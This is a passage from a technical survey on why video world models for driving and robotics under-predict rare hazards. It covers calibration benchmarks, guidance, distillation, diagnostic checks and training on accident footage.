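The other scenes fit that description less well. The models tended to roll a 1 or a 5, the two faces visible in the first frame, although all faces of a fair die are equally likely. SeeDance sent too many balls to the far left of the animated board, where they should almost never land. In roulette, five of the six models produced the rare green pocket too often. The true rate is 2.7%, but green made up 14% of WAN's usable videos, 15% of SeeDance's and 6 of Cosmos's 12. For Veo and Runway, the excess amounts to a single green each. The models' samples are often too concentrated, but not consistently on the common outcome.

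HappyHorse was the only model that produced no green, in 31 usable videos. This could easily be chance, because a perfectly calibrated model would show no green in 32 spins $(36/37)^{32} \approx 42\%$ of the time. It would take about 110 spins without a green to conclude with 95% confidence that a model produces it too rarely. CaliBench can therefore detect a model that produces a rare outcome too often but not one that produces it too rarely, which is the error that matters most for hazards. For an event with a probability of one in 10,000, the same test would need about 30,000 videos.

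Sadeghi and colleagues also prompted the models for particular faces of the die. A 2 came up in 3% of SeeDance's ordinary videos, but in three of the five videos for which they requested one. SeeDance could evidently generate a 2 but gave it too low a probability. HappyHorse never produced a 2, 3, 4 or 6 in 30 requests, so it may be unable to.

Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *PAWBench* with eleven models, 50 scenes and 50 rollouts of each. In the scenes with known odds, the models put 31% of the probability in the wrong place on average. Chance alone would have produced an error below 9.2% in 99 of 100 simulated repetitions. In scenes where only the possible outcomes are known, such as a flipped bottle, the models generated between 42% and 72% of those outcomes. Going from 50 to 100 rollouts revealed more outcomes for three of four models but left the odds about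 as wrong as before, so a planner that samples more can find missing outcomes and still misjudge how likely they are.

These models are mostly general video generators that follow text prompts. Neither benchmark tests how a driving model's predictions depend on steering and braking or includes anything as rare as a crash.

### Guidance

Why would a model that can generate several futures concentrate on a few? One suspect is classifier-free guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_c$, and one without it, $v_\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

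$$v = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction. Roughly, a larger $w$ favours outcomes that are more common with the prompt than without it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 2% of futures with the prompt "a car drives down a quiet street" and in 10% without a prompt. If guidance changed the odds exactly as described, $w = 3$ would reduce the 2% to about 0.07%. An event that the prompt makes more likely would become more common instead.

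*Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that guidance often reduces the diversity of samples. Sadeghi and colleagues tested how guidance affects the odds of each outcome, using Cosmos3-Super and the die. They made 32 videos at each of seven guidance strengths. The error was 0.17 at strengths of 1 and 1.5, which chance could explain. It was 0.31 at the default strength of 6 and 0.51 at 9. At strengths of 3 and above, the die almost never showed a six.

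Lowering the guidance reduced the share of videos with a readable result from 97% at the default setting to 78% at a strength of 1.5 and 66% at 1, so the results at those two strengths come from only 25 and 21 videos. The error also did not rise steadily with guidance, since it was 0.34 at a strength of 3 and 0.26 at 4.5. Still, changing only the guidance changed the outcomes, so guidance is at least part of the cause for this model and this scene. The other five models' interfaces do not let users change the guidance, so nobody outside the companies could repeat the test on them.

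### Fewer denoising steps

The need for speed is another possible cause. A robot or car can't wait for dozens of denoising steps, so developers try to use only a few. In the pedestrian example, a model that goes from pure noise to a finished prediction in one step must use its first guess. That guess is 0.02 whatever the noise, so the model predicts the average again.

To avoid this, developers usually train a faster "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher", a process called distillation. A popular method minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution $Q$ and the teacher's distribution $P$,

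$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

If the student never generates the pedestrian stepping out, this equals $-\log 0.98$, or about 0.02. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ would make it infinite for the same omission. *CoDMD* (2026) gives a short proof that a student able to produce only one kind of outcome does best by this measure if it produces the most likely one. A student able to produce both outcomes would do better still by matching the teacher exactly. But the average is taken over the student's own samples, so once an outcome has disappeared from them, training has no samples from which to correct the omission.

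In *Data-Forcing Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of diversity in distilled video models. They compared a teacher with a four-step student on 140 prompts, with eight videos per prompt. The student's videos differed from one another about a third less than the teacher's, and the variation in camera paths fell from 26.7 to 4.3. The average video quality score barely changed, from 0.899 to 0.901, so someone who looked only at quality would have missed the loss. Adding real videos to the distillation brought the variation in camera paths back up to 19.3 but recovered little of the other diversity. With only two steps, the videos sometimes showed almost no motion.

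Most of the loss of diversity seems to occur at the start of sampling. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, replaced only the first of a distilled image model's four steps with the teacher's version. This gave 91% of the gain in diversity from replacing more steps. They then trained a very small correction for the first step, which raised diversity by 37–48% in three image models and helped in one video model. In some tests the corrected student was more diverse than its teacher. A perfect imitation would be exactly as diverse as the teacher, so higher diversity does not necessarily mean more accurate probabilities. Neither study of distillation measured whether the students generated particular events at the right frequency.

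### Fine-tuning for appearance

Developers often fine-tune a generator to produce videos that people, or a program trained on their judgments, rate highly. A common form of this training multiplies the probability of each video by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its rating and $\beta$ controls how far the model may depart from its original behaviour. Suppose a video of an empty street scores 0.9, one of a pedestrian stepping out scores 0.7 because the legs look slightly distorted, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The probability that the pedestrian steps out then falls from 2% to about 0.3%.

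Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that image models fine-tuned in this way converge on a narrow range of high-scoring styles. Video models can also lose motion. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ratings of quality and agreement with the prompt reduced a standard measure of motion from 54.17 to 2.78, even though the ratings covered motion quality. Adding a separate reward for movement corrected this.

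Optimising for appearance does not always reduce diversity. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), a method that optimised only the starting noise for a higher aesthetic rating kept more than 99% of the samples' diversity. None of these experiments measured how likely a model was to generate a given event, so the evidence that appearance training suppresses hazards is indirect.

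### Training footage with known proportions

The concentration could also come from the footage itself, in which case the data explanation would partly account for it. Pu and colleagues tested this by training five versions of the video generator Wan2.2 on videos of falling pencils. The pencil fell to the left in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training videos, depending on the version. They then had each version generate video from a picture of an upright pencil and from a picture of one already leaning left.

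The mix of training videos strongly affected which way the upright pencil fell in the generated videos, but not in proportion. When falls to the right were 20% of the training videos, they were only about 2% of the generated falls. But when falls to the left were 20% of the training videos, they were at least 32% of the generated falls. Wan2.2 may have favoured the left before this training. If prediction always favoured the usual outcome, the less common fall's share would have shrunk in both cases.

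None of the five versions handled both pictures correctly. The upright pencil should fall left half the time and the leaning one every time. The version trained on 80% left falls showed both pencils falling left almost every time, while training on 20% made the leaning pencil fall left only half the time. Changing the proportion of left falls in the footage shifted the odds for both pictures together, but the odds should have depended on the pencil's angle.

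### When under-prediction is an error

An event with a 2% probability should be missing from about 98 of every 100 rollouts. A model that showed the pedestrian stepping out every time would also be wrong, and a car that relied on it would brake whenever someone stood at the kerb. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a generator may be able to render a rare crossing without assigning it a reliable probability.

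A world model under-predicts an event when the event happens more often than the model predicts in the same kind of situation. If 200 of 10,000 pedestrians at the kerb step out, but the model's rollouts imply that only 20 would, the model is wrong even if each rollout looks realistic.

A model can also predict the correct average rate of an event while badly underestimating the risk in the most dangerous cases. Suppose one pedestrian in twenty is looking at a phone while walking towards the road, and 30% of these step out, compared with about 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is then about 2%. A model that gives every pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out passes a test of the overall rate, but its estimate for the distracted pedestrians is fifteen times too low. Like the model with the leaning pencil, it doesn't adjust the odds to what is visible in the scene.

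To measure such errors, Wu and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best average score only if it reports the true probabilities. The choice of rule matters for rare events. If the true probability is 2% and the model's is 0.2%, the average squared error is only 1.7% worse than the best achievable, but a score based on the logarithm of the predicted probability is 29% worse, which makes the fault much easier to detect. A video model does not state a probability, however, so a tester first has to estimate one from many rollouts.

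The error changes what the car does only under some penalties. If a collision counts as 100 and braking as 5, a planner should brake when the risk exceeds 5%, so it should keep going whether the model predicts 2% or 0.2%. If a collision counts as 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%. The car should then brake for this pedestrian, but a planner that uses the model's 0.2% will keep going.

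## At which stage the event is lost

A world model can lose information about a child at the kerb at any stage between the camera and the final prediction. The three explanations place the loss at different stages, so an engineer can compare them by testing the same model at each stage.

### Four checks

Suppose a model fails to predict that a child will run into the road. For the data check, an engineer searches the training footage for children running into the road and for the collisions that follow. For the latent check, the engineer trains a probe on the latents of real clips to detect whether a child is heading for the road. For the sampling check, the engineer starts the model many times from one clip of a child heading for the road, with different noise each time, and counts the futures in which the child runs out. For the rollout check, the engineer starts the model with the child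 already in the road, lets it continue from its own predictions, and measures how long the child stays in them.

| Check | If compression discards the event | If the footage lacks the event | If prediction favours the usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: is the event in the footage? | Yes | No, or almost always with a safe ending | Yes |
| Latent: can a probe read the danger? | No | Usually, if the objects are familiar | Yes |
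| Sampling: how often does the event appear? | As often as when no danger is in view | About as often as in the footage | Less often than in the footage |
| Rollout: does the event survive many steps? | No, it is missing from the start | Only while the scene stays familiar | It fades towards the usual outcome |

The sampling check separates the explanations best if the engineer compares how often the event occurs. If it is as frequent in the samples as in the footage but more frequent in reality, the footage underrepresents it. If a model with a good latent shows the event less often than the footage does, the prediction stage is losing it. If the model shows the event equally often for a child sprinting towards the road and one standing still, the latent probably doesn't distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues warn against scoring a model by its best sample, because one good sample hides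 how little probability the model gives that outcome.

The rollout check is the least informative because all three explanations lead to failure there. Small losses also accumulate over a rollout, so if the child has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step, only about 30% of rollouts still contain the child after 60 steps.

Some results from earlier sections fit the table well. Encoders that favoured slowly changing features failed the latent check on footage full of motion, and the video generators in CaliBench failed the sampling check on ordinary dice. Hansen and Wang's tokenizer fits less neatly. It misencoded new scenes until it was trained on footage of them, and its latent size did not change, so missing data can also cause a failed latent check.

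### The earliest-stage rule

When several checks fail at once, an engineer has to decide which failure to treat as the cause. Wang and colleagues divide a system built around a world model into six stages: data and observations, state and memory, dynamics, planning, action, and feedback. They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information is corrupted, and treat later errors as its consequences. For example, if the training footage never shows what happens when a robot grips a wet glass, the model might predict a firm grip, the planner might then rank the action too highly, and the robot might drop the glass. Their rule counts this as a single failure in the data. If the model had predicted the fall and the planner had still ranked the grip too highly, the failure would belong to planning.

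The three explanations correspond roughly to the first three stages. Compression belongs to state and memory, and the bias towards usual outcomes belongs to dynamics. Wang and colleagues caution that a collision alone does not show which stage failed first, and they leave the cause open when the evidence does not settle it. The rule is also limited in practice because a model can have two independent faults. An engineer who adds the missing footage has to repeat the checks, since the model may still sample the event too rarely.

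The checks can also mislead, because a probe may read information that the planner hardly uses. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models of a simulated pushing task had almost identical probe scores for the state of the scene, 0.89 or 0.90, but their planning success ranged from 49% to 93%.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) deliberately produced such failures. They took a perfect simulator of a pole balanced on a cart and added noise to its transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but control got worse. When they instead kept the transitions exact and corrupted the encoder, the probes still did well, but the rollouts drifted far from the latents of the real future. A rollout can thus magnify a small encoder error enough that a model fails the rollout check despite passing the latent check.

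A failed probe does not prove that the latent lacks the information. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six interactive video generators by commanding them to move into walls and other obstacles. On average, they moved through the obstacle or made it vanish on 74% of routes. The researchers then trained a small network to predict from a generator's internal activations whether a command would lead to a collision. In the generator they analysed most closely, the network's predictions roughly halved the shortfall from the best available action. The same kind of network, given only the tokenizer's latents, did little or no better than blindly following the command.

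But the generator computes its activations largely from those latents, so the latents almost certainly contained the information about the wall in a form that the small network could not extract. Using the activations to identify and replace unsafe commands cut violations from 74% to 16%. Dai and colleagues suspect that the generators show movement through walls because their training videos rarely show a wall blocking a commanded movement. If so, the failure starts in the data, even though walls are common in the footage. They did not test this by adding videos of blocked movements.

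### A fall that appears only in the samples

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a loss in prediction. The researchers trained LeWorldModel, the small JEPA, on simulated tasks with irreversible accidents. In one task, an agent that takes a short route across ice may fall through. In others, a robot arm can break or a block can drop into a pit. A typical crossing fails half the time, so the training data contain many accidents.

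The latents can also represent falls. The researchers trained a linear probe to score a latent positive if it shows a fall and negative if it doesn't. When a fall happened, the probe scored the latent of the real next frame between 4.2 and 5.6, depending on the task, but scored the model's predicted latent between −1.4 and −1.7. LeWorldModel makes a single prediction under squared error, and that prediction looked like a safe crossing.

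Chowdhury and colleagues then froze the model and added a small network that turns the single prediction into many samples. They measured how well the share of samples with a fall separated moments that led to a fall from those that did not. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.59 to 0.71 with the single prediction and 0.85 to 0.94 with the samples. The probabilities were also about right. In one example on the ice, two of eight samples showed a fall, and the real rate was 29%. Letting the planner search about 20 times as many plans with the single prediction hardly helped, because the prediction did not show the fall for any of the extra plans.

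This supports the prediction explanation, but some of the improvement may come from the different training data rather than the new form of prediction. The added network trained on 5,000 episodes that LeWorldModel had never seen, and half of its training sequences came from moments just before a possible accident. The researchers chose these sequences by location, without looking at the outcome, so the selection did not distort the odds of an accident.

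### Atari rollouts that look right and score wrong

*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) examines which steps of a rollout contain the important errors. A planner compares actions by their return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. Most steps in an Atari game earn no reward, so a rollout can look convincing for 60 steps and still have the wrong return because the ball passes through the paddle once.

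Liu and Tang gave each model 36 real frames and a recorded series of actions, and had it predict the next 60 steps. A separate detector examined each pair of successive frames for a reward or the end of the game. The researchers then replaced selected pairs of predicted frames with the real frames from the same game and calculated the return again. Write $G$ for the true return, $\hat G$ for the return from the predicted frames, and $\hat G^{m}$ for the return after replacing a set of steps $m$. The share of the error that the replacement removes is

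$$R(m) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \hat G^{m} - G\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \hat G - G\rvert}.$$

They replaced the steps at which a real reward or ending occurred, plus one step on either side. For comparison, they replaced the same number of random steps.

The study covered 26 games and three released families of model, plus three models that Liu and Tang trained on Breakout. The measurements were reliable enough to count in 44 combinations of model and game. Restoring the event steps removed a median of 70% of the return error, compared with 17% for random steps, and did better than restoring random steps in 39 of the 44 combinations. On Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, restoring fewer than three of the 60 steps removed 69% of the error of a diffusion model called DIAMOND.

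The event steps looked no worse than the other steps, and their median pixel error was 0.85 times as large. When Liu and Tang restored the steps with the largest pixel error, they removed only 15% of the return error, slightly less than when they restored random steps. Two measures of perceived image quality were no better at finding the important steps. A developer who searches the worst-looking frames for missed events will therefore mostly check the wrong frames.

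The events were usually missing from the models' predictions, rather than early or late. A regression model trained on Freeway reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step, and 15% when Liu and Tang accepted a reward up to eight steps away. A few combinations of model and game instead added events that never happened. On Boxing, DIAMOND's frames implied a return of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31, and most of the error came from frames that showed a point when nobody had scored.

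Restoring the events also improved decisions. Liu and Tang had models rank eight plans for each of 150 game positions. In the seven combinations that passed their reliability tests, median regret, which measures how much worse the chosen plan was than the best one, fell from 0.565 to 0.141.

### From regression to diffusion on the same data

Liu and Tang replaced their regression model with a diffusion model trained on the same data to see whether it would keep the events. Event recall in the table is the share of real rewards that the detector also found in the predicted frames at the right step.

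| Game | Recall, regression | Recall, diffusion | Return error, regression | Return error, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Pong | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Seaquest | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| Breakout | 0.07 | 0.23 | 1.41 | 0.88 |

The regression model was trained for 30,000 updates, compared with 8,000 for the diffusion model. Its failure on Freeway can't be due to missing data, since the diffusion model found nearly all the events with the same footage. The cause is less clear on Breakout, where the diffusion model still missed 77% of the rewards and more footage might help.

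A further test by Liu and Tang undermines the apparent evidence from Freeway that regression averages the event away. They trained the same diffusion network with plain squared error, so that it made one prediction instead of drawing samples, and its recall on Freeway was 0.95. Sampling gave a higher recall on Pong, 0.80 against 0.69, but Liu and Tang conclude that most of the improvement came from the network, not from sampling or the training loss. This makes sense for games in which the recent frames and the action almost determine what comes next, because squared error has little to average when only one future is likely.

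Errors were also concentrated at events in DIAMOND, which predicts images directly without first encoding them in a separate latent, so this kind of failure can occur without compression by a tokenizer. A tokenizer may still contribute in the other two families, which Liu and Tang did not probe. Their method only compares predicted frames with real ones, so it shows when an error occurs but not which stage of the model causes it. For most of the 44 combinations, the earliest-stage rule does not identify the cause.

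### Dangers that the camera does not record

The sensors may never have recorded the danger, so all four checks can fail for a reason outside the model. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not show whether the situation is dangerous now. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows the failure once it happens, but nothing beforehand shows that it is coming.

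In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate to create an estimation gap. The wax had to stay below 72°C, and a safety filter, which overrides the robot's planned action when the world model predicts danger, was supposed to lift the pan in time. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with a colour camera and an infrared camera, but in only three with the colour camera alone.

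The colour-only model's mistakes on recorded data were mostly false alarms. It wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of the test samples, compared with 0.4% for the model that also had infrared. In one recording, it predicted overheating while the arm was lifting the pan away. If the model predicts as much danger from lifting the pan as from leaving it in place, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift.

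To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can see spilled rice but not the rice inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake once.

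Kim and colleagues measured how much an observation $X$ reveals about a safety label $Y$ by the mutual information,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. For the wax, the colour image removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image 80%. Plain accuracy hid much of this difference, at 87% and 97%, because most samples were safe and a probe that always answered "safe" would usually be right. For the rice, the colour image removed 96%, since it shows a spill clearly once it has happened. The colour-only model would therefore pass a latent check for spilled rice and fail one for a full bottle. An engineer has to probe for the warning sign as well as the accident.

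### Telling a blind sensor from a poor encoder

A probe that cannot find the temperature in a latent seems to show that compression discarded it. But the encoder computes the latent $Z$ from the observation $X$ alone, so

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

If the colour image barely reveals the temperature, no encoder can recover it, just as none can recover speed from a single sharp frame.

Kim and colleagues obtained the estimate for the wax by training a probe on the output of the world model's own encoder, so a low value could mean either that the camera did not capture the relevant information or that the encoder did not preserve it. They separated the two causes in a simulation, where they controlled what the camera could see. A vehicle heated up inside a hot area, and the colour image showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle inside, where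 the damage stayed out of sight as the heat passed the limit. With infrared images as well, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

Outside a simulation, an engineer could train a separate, powerful network on the raw video to detect the danger. If that network detects it and a probe of the latent does not, the encoder is the likely cause. If both fail, a different sensor is a better choice than a larger latent. The earliest-stage rule needs this extra test because Wang and colleagues put uninformative observations and lossy encoders in the same stage, state and memory.

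Kim and colleagues repaired the wax model without adding a sensor to the deployed robot by training it to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The new filter learned that lifting the pan helps, and lifted it in all 20 trials, but it didn't learn to tell when lifting was necessary. The colour images still showed little about the temperature, and the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with infrared.

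For the rice, they used the 50 recorded spills to set a new stopping threshold that should let through about 12% of spilling movements. The colour-only robot had to stop when the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, and the robot with touch at 24%. Each then spilled in seven of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the colour-only robot allowed the harmless movement in nine of 50 trials and the robot with touch in 30. Calibration made the colour-only robot safer but also made it refuse most safe movements.

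### How far the results carry over to rare hazards

All of these events are far more common than, say, a child who appears in one clip out of 10,000. In Liu and Tang's study, the event steps and their neighbours made up a median of 16% of each rollout, and more than half in the game Krull. About a tenth of the wax samples and a quarter of the rice samples were unsafe. A model that misses events this common may well miss rarer ones, but a fix that works with thousands of examples may fail with ten. The rise to 0.94 on Freeway is therefore a poor guide to how well a diffusion model would handle accidents.

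Atari rewards are also mostly points won or lost. The end of a game is closer to an accident, but correcting the predicted endings removed a median of only 0.7% of the return error. The study is almost entirely about rewards, so it doesn't show how well the models predict disasters. Many rewards also change a number on the screen, and no such number appears before a crash. That difference is a smaller concern because the pattern held on Pong and Freeway when Liu and Tang hid the score display.

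The finding about picture quality should carry over best, since a rare collision is even easier to miss in an average pixel error than a point in Pong is. There is also some evidence from outside Atari. In a simulated pole-on-a-cart task with infrequent rewards, restoring the event steps removed 54 percentage points more of the error than restoring random steps, for both models tested. In a ball-and-cup task, the advantage was only 8 points.

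Kim and colleagues' results are closer to the physical problem, since they come from a real robot that could burn the wax. In one respect they also logically extend to rare events, because a camera that can't see inside a bottle can't see inside it any better when spills are rare. But the researchers chose the two tasks because they knew what quantity was hidden in each, whereas nobody has a complete list of what cameras miss on a road.

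### Varying latent size, event frequency and predictor

No experiment so far has varied latent size, event frequency and type of predictor separately for the same hazard, but a simulator would make this possible. In the simulation, children could run into the street with a known probability that depends on how they move beforehand. Researchers could train models with 16, 64 or 256 numbers in each cell of the latent, show the running child in one clip in 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and use either a regression or a diffusion predictor. Repeating each of the 18 combinations three times would take 54 training runs. They would then run all four checks on every model.

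If compression causes the loss, a larger latent should improve the probe's accuracy even with the same number of examples. If the data are the cause, more examples should help at every latent size. If prediction is the cause, changing the predictor should change how often the event appears in samples but not the probe's accuracy. The causes may also interact. For example, a larger latent might help only with the rarest hazards, because an encoder with too little capacity discards those first.

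Researchers can make a hazard rarer in training data either by removing examples of it or by adding ordinary clips. In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) used the second method with simulated collisions. The objects look the same but differ in bounciness and relative weight. A short video demonstrates their behaviour, and a model then has to predict a collision from new starting positions. Rare behaviours always made up 5% of the training draws, while a common one was 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent. Any harm from a higher ratio would therefore come from competition with the common behaviour and not from a shortage of rare examples. In one illustrated case, an existing model's prediction was closer to the common behaviour even after a demonstration of the rare one. But the main comparison used object positions extracted from the video, so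 it did not test the effect of a visual latent's size.

*Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) is another partial precedent, in which rare events make up exactly 20%, 10% or 6.7% of a sequence. But the events are abstract symbols, and even the rarest is hundreds of times more common than the child who appears in one clip out of 10,000.

The added clips also must not change the true probability that a child runs out. More clips of children who approach the kerb in the same way and then stop would lower that probability, and a model that predicted fewer runners would be correct. The added clips should instead show empty streets, or children whose movements differ visibly from those of the children who run out. To compare predictors fairly, researchers would have to train the same network both to sample and to make a single prediction, as Liu and Tang did.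 The predictive encoders that failed to retain the cactus had spare capacity, so the experiment should vary the encoders' training objective as well as their size. Two objectives would double the 54 runs to 108. If the hazard appears in one clip in 10,000, each run with 100 examples of it would need a million clips.

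## Whether accident footage repairs the model

If a world model fails to predict crashes because its training footage contains almost none, training it on crashes should help. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this idea directly in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. They trained a "neutral" world model on a mix of ordinary driving footage and dashcam videos of real accidents, and compared it with two earlier driving models, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025).

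### One hundred crashes from half a second away

The researchers took 100 videos from MM-AU, a collection of accident footage, in which the car carrying the camera was involved in the crash. They started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one camera image and the car's actual path, but no information about how anyone else would move. It then generated one 25-frame video, about four seconds long. The researchers labelled each generated video by hand as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had made it.

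Collision recall is the share of these scenes for which the model predicts a collision. Half a second before impact, it was 9% for Vista, 12% for GEM and 86% for the neutral world model. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5–16%, 7–20% and 78–91%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The difficulty of predicting far ahead cannot explain it either, because the outcome is usually clear half a second before a crash. Vista and GEM also had low recall from the three earlier starting points.

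In the older models' videos without a crash, the car most often left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down or stopping. Sometimes the other vehicle kept pace with the car or the whole scene froze, so the gap between them never closed. These two kinds of error accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In the remaining videos without a crash, the other road user swerved, changed speed or disappeared. In one recording, a van crossed the car's path, but the van vanished in Vista's video and the car stopped in GEM's. For a recording of a rear-end collision, Vista's video showed the car in front moving at the same speed as the car behind, and GEM's showed it accelerating away.

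The most common error is that the model's video doesn't follow the action it was given. If a planner uses the model to simulate the car continuing forward, but the video shows the car stopping, the planner rates continuing as safe.

### How the researchers trained the neutral model

The nuScenes dataset supplied 7,700 clips of ordinary city driving. MM-AU supplied 6,194 clips of crashes and 1,745 uneventful clips from earlier in the same videos. Few clips showed a turn, so the researchers repeated each turning clip five times. The final mixture was 48.9% nuScenes and 51.1% MM-AU, with crashes making up 41% of the total.

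The researchers started from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, and first trained its diffusion network on this mixture with the ordinary loss. They then froze that network and trained an added branch that takes in the car's path and, optionally, boxes marking where other road users will be. The encoder kept its original parameters throughout, yet it preserved enough information for 86% recall without being adapted to accidents. This is evidence against compression as the main reason for missing crashes so close to impact, but it is little evidence about whether compression loses a distant child.

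While training the added branch, the researchers gave extra weight to the parts of the latent that represent road users. They drew a mask of the boxes, passed it and an empty mask through the encoder, and squared the difference between the two latents. After scaling, this gives a map $\bar A$ that is large where there are road users. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(s)\sum_{t,c,i,j}\big(1+q_t\,\bar A_{t,c,i,j}\big)\big(\hat z_{t,c,i,j}-z_{t,c,i,j}\big)^2\Big].$$

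Here $z$ is the true latent and $\hat z$ is the model's estimate. The indices give the frame $t$, the channel $c$ (one of the four numbers in each cell) and the cell's position $i,j$. The factor $\lambda(s)$ is the usual weight for noise level $s$, and $q_t$ is 1 if the model received boxes for that frame and 0 otherwise. The background always keeps a weight of 1, so the model is still trained on ordinary scenery.

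The extra weight is small. The scaling makes the squares of $\bar A$ in each channel add up to 1 over the whole clip, which has 25 frames of 40 by 64 cells, or 64,000 positions. If a car fills a tenth of the picture in every frame and the mask affects its 6,400 positions equally, each position gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or about 1%. For a pedestrian who fills 0.5% of the picture, each position gets about 6%.

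### Whether the data or the loss made the difference

The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in both its data and its loss, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports collision recall with only one of them changed. The researchers did train a version without the box loss, but they used it to test how closely generated vehicles and pedestrians follow boxes that the user supplies. The full model followed the boxes more closely, especially for pedestrians. The collision test is different because the model has to predict for itself where everyone will go.

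The formula suggests that the loss contributed little to the 86%. The extra weight is small and applies only to frames for which the model receives boxes, since $q_t$ is otherwise zero. In the collision test, the model receives no boxes for future frames. The accident clips are therefore the more likely cause, though only a direct comparison could confirm this.

Even if the added clips caused the improvement, the crashes in them may not be the reason. The test scenes come from the same collection as the training accidents, so the neutral model had learned what MM-AU's dashcam video looks like and how cars move in it. That alone could help it avoid the older models' most common failure, which was not keeping the car on its path. A version trained on nuScenes and only the uneventful MM-AU clips would show how much the crashes add.

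A model may also infer the crash from the car's path. The models receive the car's position at about 0.8, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.3 seconds after prediction starts. When prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions come after the crash. A car that has just been hit may stop abruptly or move sideways, and a model trained on thousands of crashes could learn to recognise such a path. Vista and GEM received the same positions but had far less opportunity to learn this connection.

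The sampling settings also differed. Guidance strength was fixed at 2.5 for Vista and 1.5 for GEM, but for the neutral model it rose from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last. Vista was about two years old and GEM about one, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current driving simulator would do.

An earlier study, *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), isolates the effect of data more cleanly, though for a different outcome. It added about 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA, some with random steering and speed, to about four million real ones. The average difference between the requested path and the path in the generated video was 1.18 without the simulated clips and 0.86 with them. It was 1.89 for Vista and 0.58 for real video, which sets the practical limit of the measurement. Unsafe driving in a simulator can thus teach a model to follow a path in real scenes,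 but this test used only paths driven by human experts and did not count collisions.

### When nearly every predicted collision is false

The Wisconsin researchers also tested the models on clips without collisions, because a model that predicted a crash every time would have a collision recall of 100%. The neutral model predicted a collision in four of 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU (8%), compared with one (2%) for each of the older models. No model predicted a collision in more than one of the 100 nuScenes clips. The neutral model's scores on standard measures of video quality were similar to or better than those of the older models, so the accident footage did not make ordinary scenes worse.

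Whether 8% is low depends on how common collisions are. If a share $\pi$ of clips really lead to a collision, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-collision rate, the probability that a predicted collision is real is

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{predicted}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose one clip in a million leads to a collision. Over a million clips, the neutral model would have an 86% chance of predicting that collision, and would also predict about 80,000 false ones at a false-alarm rate of 8%, or 10,000 at 1%. Only about one predicted collision in 93,000 would be real at the higher rate, and one in 11,600 at the lower. An hour of driving contains 900 four-second clips, so the model would predict 72 false collisions an hour at the higher rate or nine at the lower, while a real collision would come up about once every 1,100 hours.

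The false-collision rate would have to fall below one in a million for half the predicted collisions to be real. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3.5 million uneventful clips without a false collision, by the rule of three. The neutral model takes 23 seconds to generate one clip on a single graphics processor, so the test would take two and a half years on that processor.

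Accident footage can also make a model too pessimistic. If the neutral model has learned its training mixture faithfully, it expects crashes to make up 41% of clips. Suppose it generates a crash in half its samples of an ambiguous scene. To convert those even odds to ordinary traffic, one multiplies them by the real odds of a crash and divides by the odds in the training mixture:

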